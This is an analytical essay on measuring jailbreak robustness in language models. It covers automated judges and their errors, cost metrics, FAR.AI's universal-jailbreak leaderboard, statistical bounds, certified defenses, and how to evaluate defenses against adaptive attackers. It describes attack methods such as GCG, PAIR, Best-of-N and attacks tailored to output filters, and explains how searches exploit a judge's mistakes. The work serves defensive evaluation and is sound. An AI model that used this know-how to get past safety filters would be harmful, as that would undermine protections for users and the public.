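The simplest judges search a reply for refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, is a scoring method designed to exclude "empty" jailbreaks, in which the target does not refuse but gives no real help either. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

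$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625. A reply scores 0, the same as a refusal, if it gets the lowest rating on both measures. Convincing instructions can still be wrong, so a high score does not prove that they would work.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and compared three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. One attack translated each request into a less common language. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% with the phrase list, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

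No judge was strictest in every case. For an attack based on fictional scenes, the ASR was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge. The attack with the highest ASR under the Qwen3 judge (52.7%) used the same Qwen3 model to write its inputs, and its ASR under the classifier was only 6.7%. A judge may be more lenient toward replies to inputs that the same model wrote, but this experiment can't show whether that happened. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, so we can't tell from the disagreements alone which judge was right.

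*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with people. It collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, and tested the judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge would have ranked them correctly between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

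The judges' near-random accuracy describes doubtful cases, not all replies, because the study labeled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The result can therefore be consistent with the much higher accuracy of other judges, such as the 89% agreement with people that FAR.AI reported for its own. Doubtful cases still matter a great deal to an ASR, because every reported success is a reply that some judge flagged.

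### How a search exploits a judge

A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a success. False positives accumulate over repeated tries, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attacker that makes 100 tries at each request will have a measured ASR of 63% against a target that never complies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes attacks that can find a judge's mistakes through volume alone from attacks that optimize the judge's verdict directly. Best-of-N is of the first kind and makes up to 10,000 tries per request in the study. GCG-REINFORCE is of the second kind. It includes the judge's verdict in its objective, so its search may favor inputs whose replies the judge misclassifies. In the study, human ratings of harmfulness did not rise consistently as the attacks optimized their inputs. However, the human labels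 covered only replies that had already passed one judge, so this result does not mean that the searches achieved nothing.

The study corrects an attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. An ASR of 80% with a precision of 40% becomes 32%. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest corrected ASR.

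The correction fits an attack that stops at its first flagged reply. If an attacker instead collected three flagged replies to the same request, and each had an independent 40% chance of being genuine, at least one would be genuine 78% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. The correction also omits successes that the judge missed, so its estimate can be too low.

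Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. For several kinds of request in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The three-judge rule in MT-JailBench can remove mistakes that only one or two judges make, but not mistakes that all three share. Choosing requests that are easier to judge partly helps. When the study kept only the 41 kinds of request on which its judges were most accurate, average accuracy rose to 70%. However, a benchmark limited to easily judged harms could miss subtler ones.

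### Counting computation instead of tries

Tries can also differ enormously in how much computation they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack by the number of basic arithmetic operations it needs, called floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 trillion for 100 tokens.

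One version of GCG, the gradient attack, calculates a gradient and runs the target model on 128 candidate inputs at each step. This takes about as much computation as 131 ordinary runs, or roughly 180 trillion operations for a target of the size used. A step of PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after seeing the reply, runs the target only once, along with an attacker model and a judge. Giving both attacks the same limit of ten steps therefore allows GCG far more computation on the target.

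For each limit of $\lambda$ steps, the researchers calculate $R(\lambda)$, the share of trials that succeed within the limit, and $C(\lambda)$, the average computation per trial. If step $t$ costs $c(t)$ on average, then

$$C(\lambda)=\sum_{t=1}^{\lambda} c(t)\,\big(1-R(t-1)\big), \qquad R(0)=0$$

because a trial stops adding to the cost once it succeeds, so only a share $1-R(t-1)$ of the trials reach step $t$. The risk-compute curve plots $R$ against $C$ as the limit rises, in this study up to ten steps.

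Two numbers summarize the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation used per request at the first limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far. This average includes the failures, so the cost per successful request can be up to twice as high. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation used:

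$$\mathrm{AE}=\frac{1}{C_{\max}}\int R\,dC$$

An attack that succeeds early has a higher average efficiency than one that reaches the same ASR late. The formula as written gives the average height of the curve, which is between 0 and 1. But the published values are in risk per trillion operations, which would require dividing by computation again, so they are more useful for comparing attacks than as probabilities.

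Average efficiency can distinguish between attacks that never reach 50% risk. For example, neither GCG nor PAIR reached that level against the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 after its first stage of fine-tuning. Compute to 50% risk was therefore infinite for both, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 HarmBench behaviors, with ten repeats. Under GCG, the following two models rank in opposite orders by attack success rate (ASR) and by computation.

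| Target | ASR within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 189.0 |

The smaller model is slightly more robust as measured by ASR, but the larger one takes more than twice as much computation to break. Most of that gap is due to size, since a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.75 times as much computation per token as a 4-billion-parameter one. An attacker who has to run the target does need this extra computation, but a developer who wants to know which model had better safety training should correct for it.

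The same issue affects comparisons within a model family. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, the number of parameters rose 14-fold and the compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold. Much of that increase came from running a bigger model. For an attack that picks at random from eight fixed templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold, and the ASR fell only from 99% to 94%.

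A curve can also show trade-offs that a single ASR misses. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Against PAIR, it was easier to break than Qwen3-4B at low budgets and harder at high ones, so the two curves cross. Against GCG, it was easier to break at every budget. The computation needed to break it with templates varied about fivefold between categories of harm, which an average over all requests would not show.

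These measurements cover only a small part of what the attacks can do. Ten steps of 128 candidates make 1,280 inputs, far fewer than in a standard GCG run. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular defense, and an automated judge decided every success. The measured computation also includes the judge's, which attackers who read the replies themselves would not need.

### Queries, operations, dollars and hours

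Computation is the attacker's main cost in some attacks and almost irrelevant in others. Each common unit of effort leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Exposure to monitoring and query limits | The attacker's own computation, the length of each query, and the work of designing the attack |
| Floating-point operations | Computation across very different kinds of attack | Human work, prices, hardware limits, and the risk of a ban |
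| Dollars | Total spending, which can be compared with what success is worth | Changes in price, and any work or equipment that nobody bills for |
| Expert hours | Human effort in finding or designing an attack | Computation, luck, and differences in skill, tools and prior knowledge |

The choice of unit for measuring effort can reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose attack A needs one hour of expert work at $100 an hour and 10,000 queries at 0.2 cents each, while attack B needs seven hours of the same work and 50 queries at 2 cents each. B uses far fewer queries but costs $701, compared with $120 for A.

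The attacker pays query costs with each use, but pays for design time only once if the attack can be reused. If B is a universal jailbreak, one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, its $700 of design work (seven hours) comes to 70 cents per request over 1,000 requests. An attacker with only one question pays the full $700. An average cost per success therefore needs to be reported with the number of intended uses.

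Research on attacks still rarely includes dollar figures. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) observes that evaluations of AI agents for computer security commonly measure peak ability with generous computing budgets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) does give dollar figures, reporting that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break.

Expert time matters most for well-defended products, where finding an attack may take more skill than computation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak that got the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later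 model, a roughly 40-fold increase.

The jailbreaks for the two models performed similarly, so the comparison uses a similar standard of success for both. But the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and they exclude the work of discovering it. The seven hours included inventing a new attack. If someone published that attack, the later model might also take only minutes to break until its developer fixed the weakness. The 40-fold increase therefore reflects which attacks were already known as well as the strength of the safeguards.

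Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks as defenses have improved. If testers become faster through practice, attack time could stay constant even when the safeguards have improved.

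The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in a later test, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5. This is close to the seven hours for the earlier biology test, but the model and the type of harm were different, so the similar times do not show that the safeguards were equally strong.

The hours an expert needs are also a poor guide to how long a less skilled attacker would take. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like its own. It also cautions that its measure of success, how often the model complies, does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

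## What can be concluded when the search finds no jailbreak?

A search that finds nothing still limits how high the success rate can be. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection, and each draw works with probability $p$. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. If $p$ were 1%, that chance would be about 0.004%, so 1,000 failures in a row would be strong evidence against a rate that high. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of total failure is exactly 5%. For $n$ draws,

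$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which gives about 0.3% for 1,000 draws. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The bound applies only to further independent draws made in the same way from the same collection. The four-byte program from the fuzzing example shows how weak this guarantee can be. A tester who made 1,000 random guesses would almost certainly see no crash, and would be right to put the crash rate for random guesses below 0.3%. Yet a coverage-guided fuzzer, which builds on partial progress, would find the crash in about 10,000 tries or fewer on average.

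Likewise, the bound does not limit a jailbreak agent that learns from replies. For example, the search by Nasr and colleagues usually succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while a fixed template never did. The bound also does not limit an attacker who sees no replies but knows which ingredients tend to work and draws from a better collection of them.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak for them. An attack counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

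Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, most of which they adapted from public sources. Every attack contains one of 23 core blocks, which carry the harmful request. It can also include any of 21 additions, one of 17 transformations of the text or medium, and one of six scripted follow-up messages. More than $10^8$ combinations are valid. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, with both sets spread about evenly over the core blocks.

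Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. The first stage rejects few good attacks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
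|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Gemini's results show how much the collection matters. Only 1.8% of the random attacks on it were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A tester with only the random attacks could have confidently concluded that the rate was below 3%. That would have been correct for random combinations, but the expert's rate was more than 15 times that limit.

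For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three puts the success rate of random attacks below 0.3%. If every combination were equally likely to be drawn, there could still be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the $10^8$ combinations. The expert's 500 failures are more reassuring because the expert's attacks were much stronger on the other two models. But all 500 attacks came from one person, who did not tailor them to any target, so they are not independent draws from what skilled attackers might try.

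One result suggests that random search is still informative about what an expert would find. When the ten combinations of domain and weaker model are ranked by attack success rate, the order is nearly the same for the random attacks as for the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively, without finding different ones. However, both sets of attacks used the same 67 building blocks, so this result doesn't show how well an attack built from other components would work.

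### What the zeros leave out

A model may still give many harmful replies when the search finds no universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on 60% of the requests in every domain would not count as universal. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, their automated judge found that GPT-5.6 Sol had complied with one of 72 cyber requests.

The judge's errors also lower the counts. If it missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, as it did overall in the hand-labeled sample, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The miss rate probably varies between attacks, though. In explosives, a perfect attack would score 73% by the same calculation, yet both weaker models had universal jailbreaks in that domain. The judge may recognize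 successes more reliably when the attack is strong.

The two zeros also seem to come from different defenses. Anthropic's interface rejected every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rejected at that point ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the domain and request set. If the same filter also stopped most of the 1,500 attacks on Fable 5, the test is weak evidence of how the model itself would respond to an attack that got through.

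### How FAR.AI puts a price on failure

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages: the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Since an attacker may need only one, Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost a frugal attacker to find the first. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that survive go through a test on 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

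$$\bar c\,\times\,\big[\,8+\bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\,\times\,\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\,\times\,\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test, $V$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 5% of candidates pass the first test, and the weights $w_v$ of 1,000 candidates add up to 20. The attacker then has to go through 50 candidates at an average of 12.75 attempts each, which costs about $6.40.

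The last factor raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. It compares two ways of counting them:

$$N_{\text{ind}}=\frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_v w_v^2}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}}$$

Here $\rho_{uv}$ measures the overlap between candidates $u$ and $v$ as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either. Blocks that every candidate contains don't count. If three equally good candidates share nothing, $N_{\text{ind}}$ and $N_{\text{eff}}$ are both 3 and the estimated cost stays the same. If each pair has an overlap of one half, $N_{\text{eff}}$ falls to 1.5 and the estimate doubles. If all three are identical, the estimate triples.

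Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. This is a sensible judgment about weaknesses, but it does not follow from the attacker they describe. An attacker who draws candidates in random order will reach the first of ten working ones just as quickly whether or not the ten are alike. Correcting for similarity makes more sense as a discount on the evidence, because we can infer less from ten similar successes about how an attacker with different building blocks would do.

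With this method, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 for the frugal attacker. In the full results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. The post instead describes the $58 attack as working in every domain.

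When no candidate is universal, the weights add up to almost zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3, following the rule of three. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 on average. The paper reports 95% confidence that an attacker would spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists.

That wording is too strong, because the calculation only bounds the average amount attackers spend to succeed. If that average were $14,200 for this kind of random search, about 63% of attackers would succeed for less.

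The $14,200 estimate is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain with no universal jailbreak, although the models have different prices. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the first test, even though the formula would have that attacker make 103 attempts per candidate instead of about eight. Gemini's estimate for cyber, by contrast, rises from $581 to $6,200 when the attacker skips that test. The $14,200 therefore looks more like a common ceiling on what the test could measure than the cost of breaking any particular model. The ranking of the models is less sensitive to the settings of the estimate than the dollar amounts are. When Timm and colleagues varied those settings, the two models with no universal jailbreaks were always the most expensive to break, followed by Gemini and then Grok.

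### The attacks that FAR.AI excluded

All 1,500 attacks were static, because searching against the live target would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to stall. Leaving them out therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with zero successful attacks. The results are good evidence that recombining well-known attacks rarely works on these models, but weak evidence about how they would hold up against an attacker that learns from their replies.

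Tests with adaptive attacks support this reading. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. The two results are compatible because the study counted successes on individual requests, and an attack can succeed on some requests without being universal.

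The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for models on which FAR.AI found none. One of these models is GPT-5.5, which the institute jailbroke in six hours. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 afterwards, so it may have found no universal jailbreak because of the updates or because its attacks were weaker.

The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some of which took only hours to develop. OpenAI fixed the attacks it learned of, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

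Claude Fable 5 also had a known weakness shortly before its zero result. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic redeployed it on July 1, after the problem had been addressed, and FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13. The result applies only to the product on sale that week, because later changes to the model or its filters could make it easier or harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out.

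People can also find weaknesses that appear too rarely for a short test to catch. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a November 2026 contest in which people attacked 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts, while the easiest model failed on 11.4%. At a 0.3% failure rate, a tester who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The contest's rates count individual failures rather than universal jailbreaks, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts.

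FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards asks developers to ensure that no known or easily found attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model can pass and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

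### How likely is the next try to reveal something new?

A tester who has found and fixed some weaknesses will want to know how many remain. Software testers have borrowed a method for this from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) treats each kind of program behavior as a species and each test input as a sighting.

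The basic estimate comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. If $f_1$ types have appeared exactly once in $n$ tries, the chance that the next try shows a new type is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 random tries and sees 12 types of failure exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next try will show a new type of failure is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This is because, if we set aside one of the 10,000 tries at random, there is a 0.12% chance that it is one of the 12 whose type of failure doesn't appear in the other 9,999. The next try is in almost the same position as the one set aside. The estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such types instead of 12.

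Failure types that appeared many times don't affect the estimate. Finding the same failure 5,000 times reveals a lot about that failure but little about the others. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is clearly too confident. The rule of three is more useful in that case, and gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate after 10,000 tries.

The estimate also depends on what the tester treats as a type, because distinct weaknesses in a language model are hard to count. Suppose that in 10,000 tries, 500 different templates succeed once each. The estimated chance of a new type is 5% if the tester treats each template as its own type, but zero if all 500 exploit one weakness and the tester treats them as one type.

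### When the search changes as it goes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every try comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of an adaptive search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. In the four-byte program, for example, a mutation has almost no chance of reaching the third comparison before the fuzzer gets the first byte right. Once the fuzzer has an input with two correct bytes, each mutation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the third byte right as well. Data from the early tries would make finding the third byte look nearly impossible.

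A jailbreak agent can do the opposite and produce an equally misleading estimate. If it finds a tactic that works on its 500th try and then repeats that tactic 9,500 times, few of its 10,000 tries will be of a type seen only once. The estimated chance of a new type will be close to zero because the agent stopped trying new tactics.

A tester can bound an adaptive agent's success rate by treating each whole run as a single trial. If the tester starts the agent afresh 30 times and every run fails, the chance that another such run would succeed is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The agent can adapt freely within a run, as long as the runs share no memory and the target stays the same. This bound is much weaker than the one the same number of independent queries would give. At 300 queries per run, 30 runs use 9,000 queries, and reaching a bound of 0.3% would take about 1,000 runs, or 300,000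 queries. Either bound applies only to the agent and query budget tested.

### Why a long silence is weak evidence

The chance of a new discovery usually falls as a search goes on, because the easy discoveries come first. Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how quickly this happens in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, using nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took about twice as many machines, but the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grew exponentially with each additional bug.

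A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random input triggers the first once in 1,000 tries, the second once in 2,000, the third once in 4,000, and so on. After 1,000 tries, the tester has probably found the first bug. Doubling the number of tries then finds about one more, so finding 11 takes about a million tries. A tester who stops at a million after seeing nothing new in the last 100,000 hasn't come close to finding them all.

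If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, even a very large search can miss many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. In the simple model, searching for another 700,000 GPU-hours would find about one more type of weakness.

Böhme and Falk studied ordinary programs, so the exact pattern may not hold for jailbreak searches. Their result is also about adding resources to the same fuzzer. A better search can make a rare failure common, as coverage guidance does with the four-byte program, and the next discovery then takes fewer resources. So a defender can't assume that someone with a different method will need a lot of resources to find the next jailbreak.

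### What can a defender prove?

Some defenses have a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack that meets its assumptions, including untried attacks. For these defenses, the assumptions matter more than the number of tests.

One approach, called smoothing, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, sends each to the model and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. It comes from image classification, where adding random noise to a picture can guarantee that no sufficiently small change alters the classifier's answer. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, also repair the wording of each altered copy before the model sees it. They prove that a defense with $N$ copies refuses a prompt with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

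$$\alpha \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the model refuses a single altered copy. To guarantee refusal 95% of the time, a defense with ten copies needs $\alpha$ to be at least 89%, and one with 100 copies needs 62%. The condition is stricter than necessary. With ten copies, a direct calculation shows that 70% is enough.

The theorem does not give the value of $\alpha$ for a particular attack. An attacker can look for a prompt that usually still works after being altered, and if $\alpha$ falls below one half, the vote helps the attacker. If $\alpha$ is 40%, the model would refuse one copy 40% of the time, but a vote among 100 copies would refuse less than 3% of the time.

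To ensure that $\alpha$ is high enough, Lin and colleagues add the assumption that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to how much of the prompt the defense alters. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant normally sets a maximum rate of change, and the proof needs a minimum. Nothing ensures such a minimum for a prompt that an attacker has designed to resist alteration. The guarantee also relies on the defense's own judge to decide which replies are refusals, so it can fail when the judge is wrong.

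Erase-and-check, a defense by Kumar and colleagues, has a guarantee closer to those for images. In its simplest form, it removes words from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a fixed number, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added a string of that length or less to a harmful request, one of the versions will be the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it. Lin and colleagues report that the method tends to refuse harmless requests.

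Rules enforced outside the model can support a stronger guarantee, but about a different kind of harm. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an assistant in which ordinary program code assigns a trust level to each source of text: the operator, the user, documents and web pages. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest of their levels. The code allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. Because the number of levels is finite, Shkolnikov could check every case and prove that untrusted text can't change the assistant's task or authorize an action.

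The proof holds for any model, even one trained to help the attacker, provided that the code works as specified, each text gets the right label, and nobody has compromised the operator or the component that carries out actions. A web page given the operator's label by mistake would have the operator's authority.

The proof also does not cover what the assistant writes, so a web page could still lead it to give the user a false summary. Shkolnikov reduces this risk by having the model strip instructions from less trusted text. With this defense, a version of Google's Gemma 4 resisted 94% of attacks in a one-time test, up from 27%, and 87% when the attacks were adaptive.

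This kind of guarantee suits prompt injections better than jailbreaks, because the harm from a jailbreak is usually in the text of the reply. A rule that keeps web pages from authorizing actions doesn't stop a model from telling its user how to build a weapon.

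## How should a defense evaluation model an adaptive adversary?

Few defenses against jailbreaks come with a useful mathematical guarantee, so developers usually have to attack a defense to find out how well it works. The result then depends on which attackers they try. An evaluation can allow for adaptive attackers in eight steps:

1. State what the defense should prevent, against whom and within what budget. Otherwise no result can prove the claim wrong.
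2. Fix what the attacker knows and what feedback it gets. Knowledge of the design can matter a great deal, as it did in the attack on the MELON defense.
3. Run several kinds of attacker: random choice among known tactics, an agent that learns which tactics work, an agent that plans conversations, an attack built for this defense, and people. Each can miss weaknesses that another finds, and the random baseline shows how much the other searches gain from being adaptive.
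4. Tune the attacks on one set of requests and report results on another. An attack can otherwise exploit quirks of particular requests.
5. Raise the budget until success levels off. If success is still climbing when the test ends, the final figure mostly reflects when the tester stopped.
6. Check the attacks for faults, using the tests that researchers developed for image classifiers. A broken attack makes any defense look good.
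7. Count false refusals and other losses to ordinary users. A model that refused everything would stop every jailbreak.
8. Publish success at each budget, along with the uncertainty, the costs and the judge's error rate. Readers can then work out what the result means for an attacker richer or poorer than the one in the test.

The third step should include both human and automated attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people broke scenarios that an automated search could not. Conversely, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reports an automated attack that evades deployed classifier safeguards of a kind that had survived thousands of hours of human testing.

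Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), show how much an attacker's success depends on the number of attempts. An adaptive attacker placed prompt injections in coding tasks and succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The shortfall suggests that some cases were much harder than others, so a tester could not have predicted the rates for ten and 100 attempts from the rate for one. Three data points can't show whether the success rate would level off before reaching 100%, although the paper describes a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition".

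### Testing a hypothetical output filter

Suppose a company adds an output filter to its chatbot. The filter reads each finished reply and replaces it with a stock refusal if the reply seems to give dangerous help. The company claims that an attacker who can make 300 queries for each harmful request will get usable help with fewer than 5% of those requests, and that the filter blocks at most 0.5% of ordinary replies.

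"Usable help" needs a definition before the test begins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the attack works on, how much human effort it takes, and how easily someone could find it. The company in this example cares mainly about the first, so its judge counts a reply as usable help only if it would advance a dangerous project. The judge must also differ from the filter so the two don't share blind spots. People read a sample of the replies that got through.

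The general-purpose attackers see only the chatbot's replies. The attack built for the filter has its own copy of the filter and can check a reply against it. The company may object that no outsider has such a copy, but someone could steal one or train an imitation. The tester tunes all the attacks on 100 requests, then runs them on 200 others with these hypothetical results:

| Attacker | 10 queries per request | 100 queries | 300 queries | 1,000 queries |
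|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tactic | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Tactic-selecting agent | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Planning agent | 0.5% | 3% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Attack built for the filter | 2% | 11% | 17% | 18% |

Without the last row, the company's claim would appear to hold. The attack built for the filter breaks 17% of requests within 300 queries. More than tripling the query limit breaks only two more requests, so this search has roughly leveled off, though a better attack might break more.

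The tester reports each share $\hat p$ of $n$ requests with a 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation when a rate is close to 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

An observed rate of 17% on 200 requests gives an interval of about 12% to 23%, which clearly contradicts the claim that the rate is below 5%. The planning agent's 4% gives an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, so even a test without the purpose-built attack would not have confirmed the claim. Confirming it with an observed rate of 4% would take about 1,800 requests. These intervals reflect only the chance involved in which requests the tester drew. Judge errors and variation between runs add further uncertainty.

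The tester then switches the filter off, and the planning agent breaks 60% of the requests. This confirms that the agent works and that the filter stops most of its attacks. If the agent had broken only 5% without the filter, the tester would have learned almost nothing about the filter from the agent's 4% with it on. The tester also finds three requests that the planning agent broke within 300 queries and the purpose-built attack did not. Together the two attacks break 18.5%, although an attacker who ran both would need up to 600 queries per request.

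Experts cannot work through 200 requests by hand, so three of them spend 40 hours on 20 requests. They break four, including one that no program had broken. The tester reports that result separately, with effort measured in hours.

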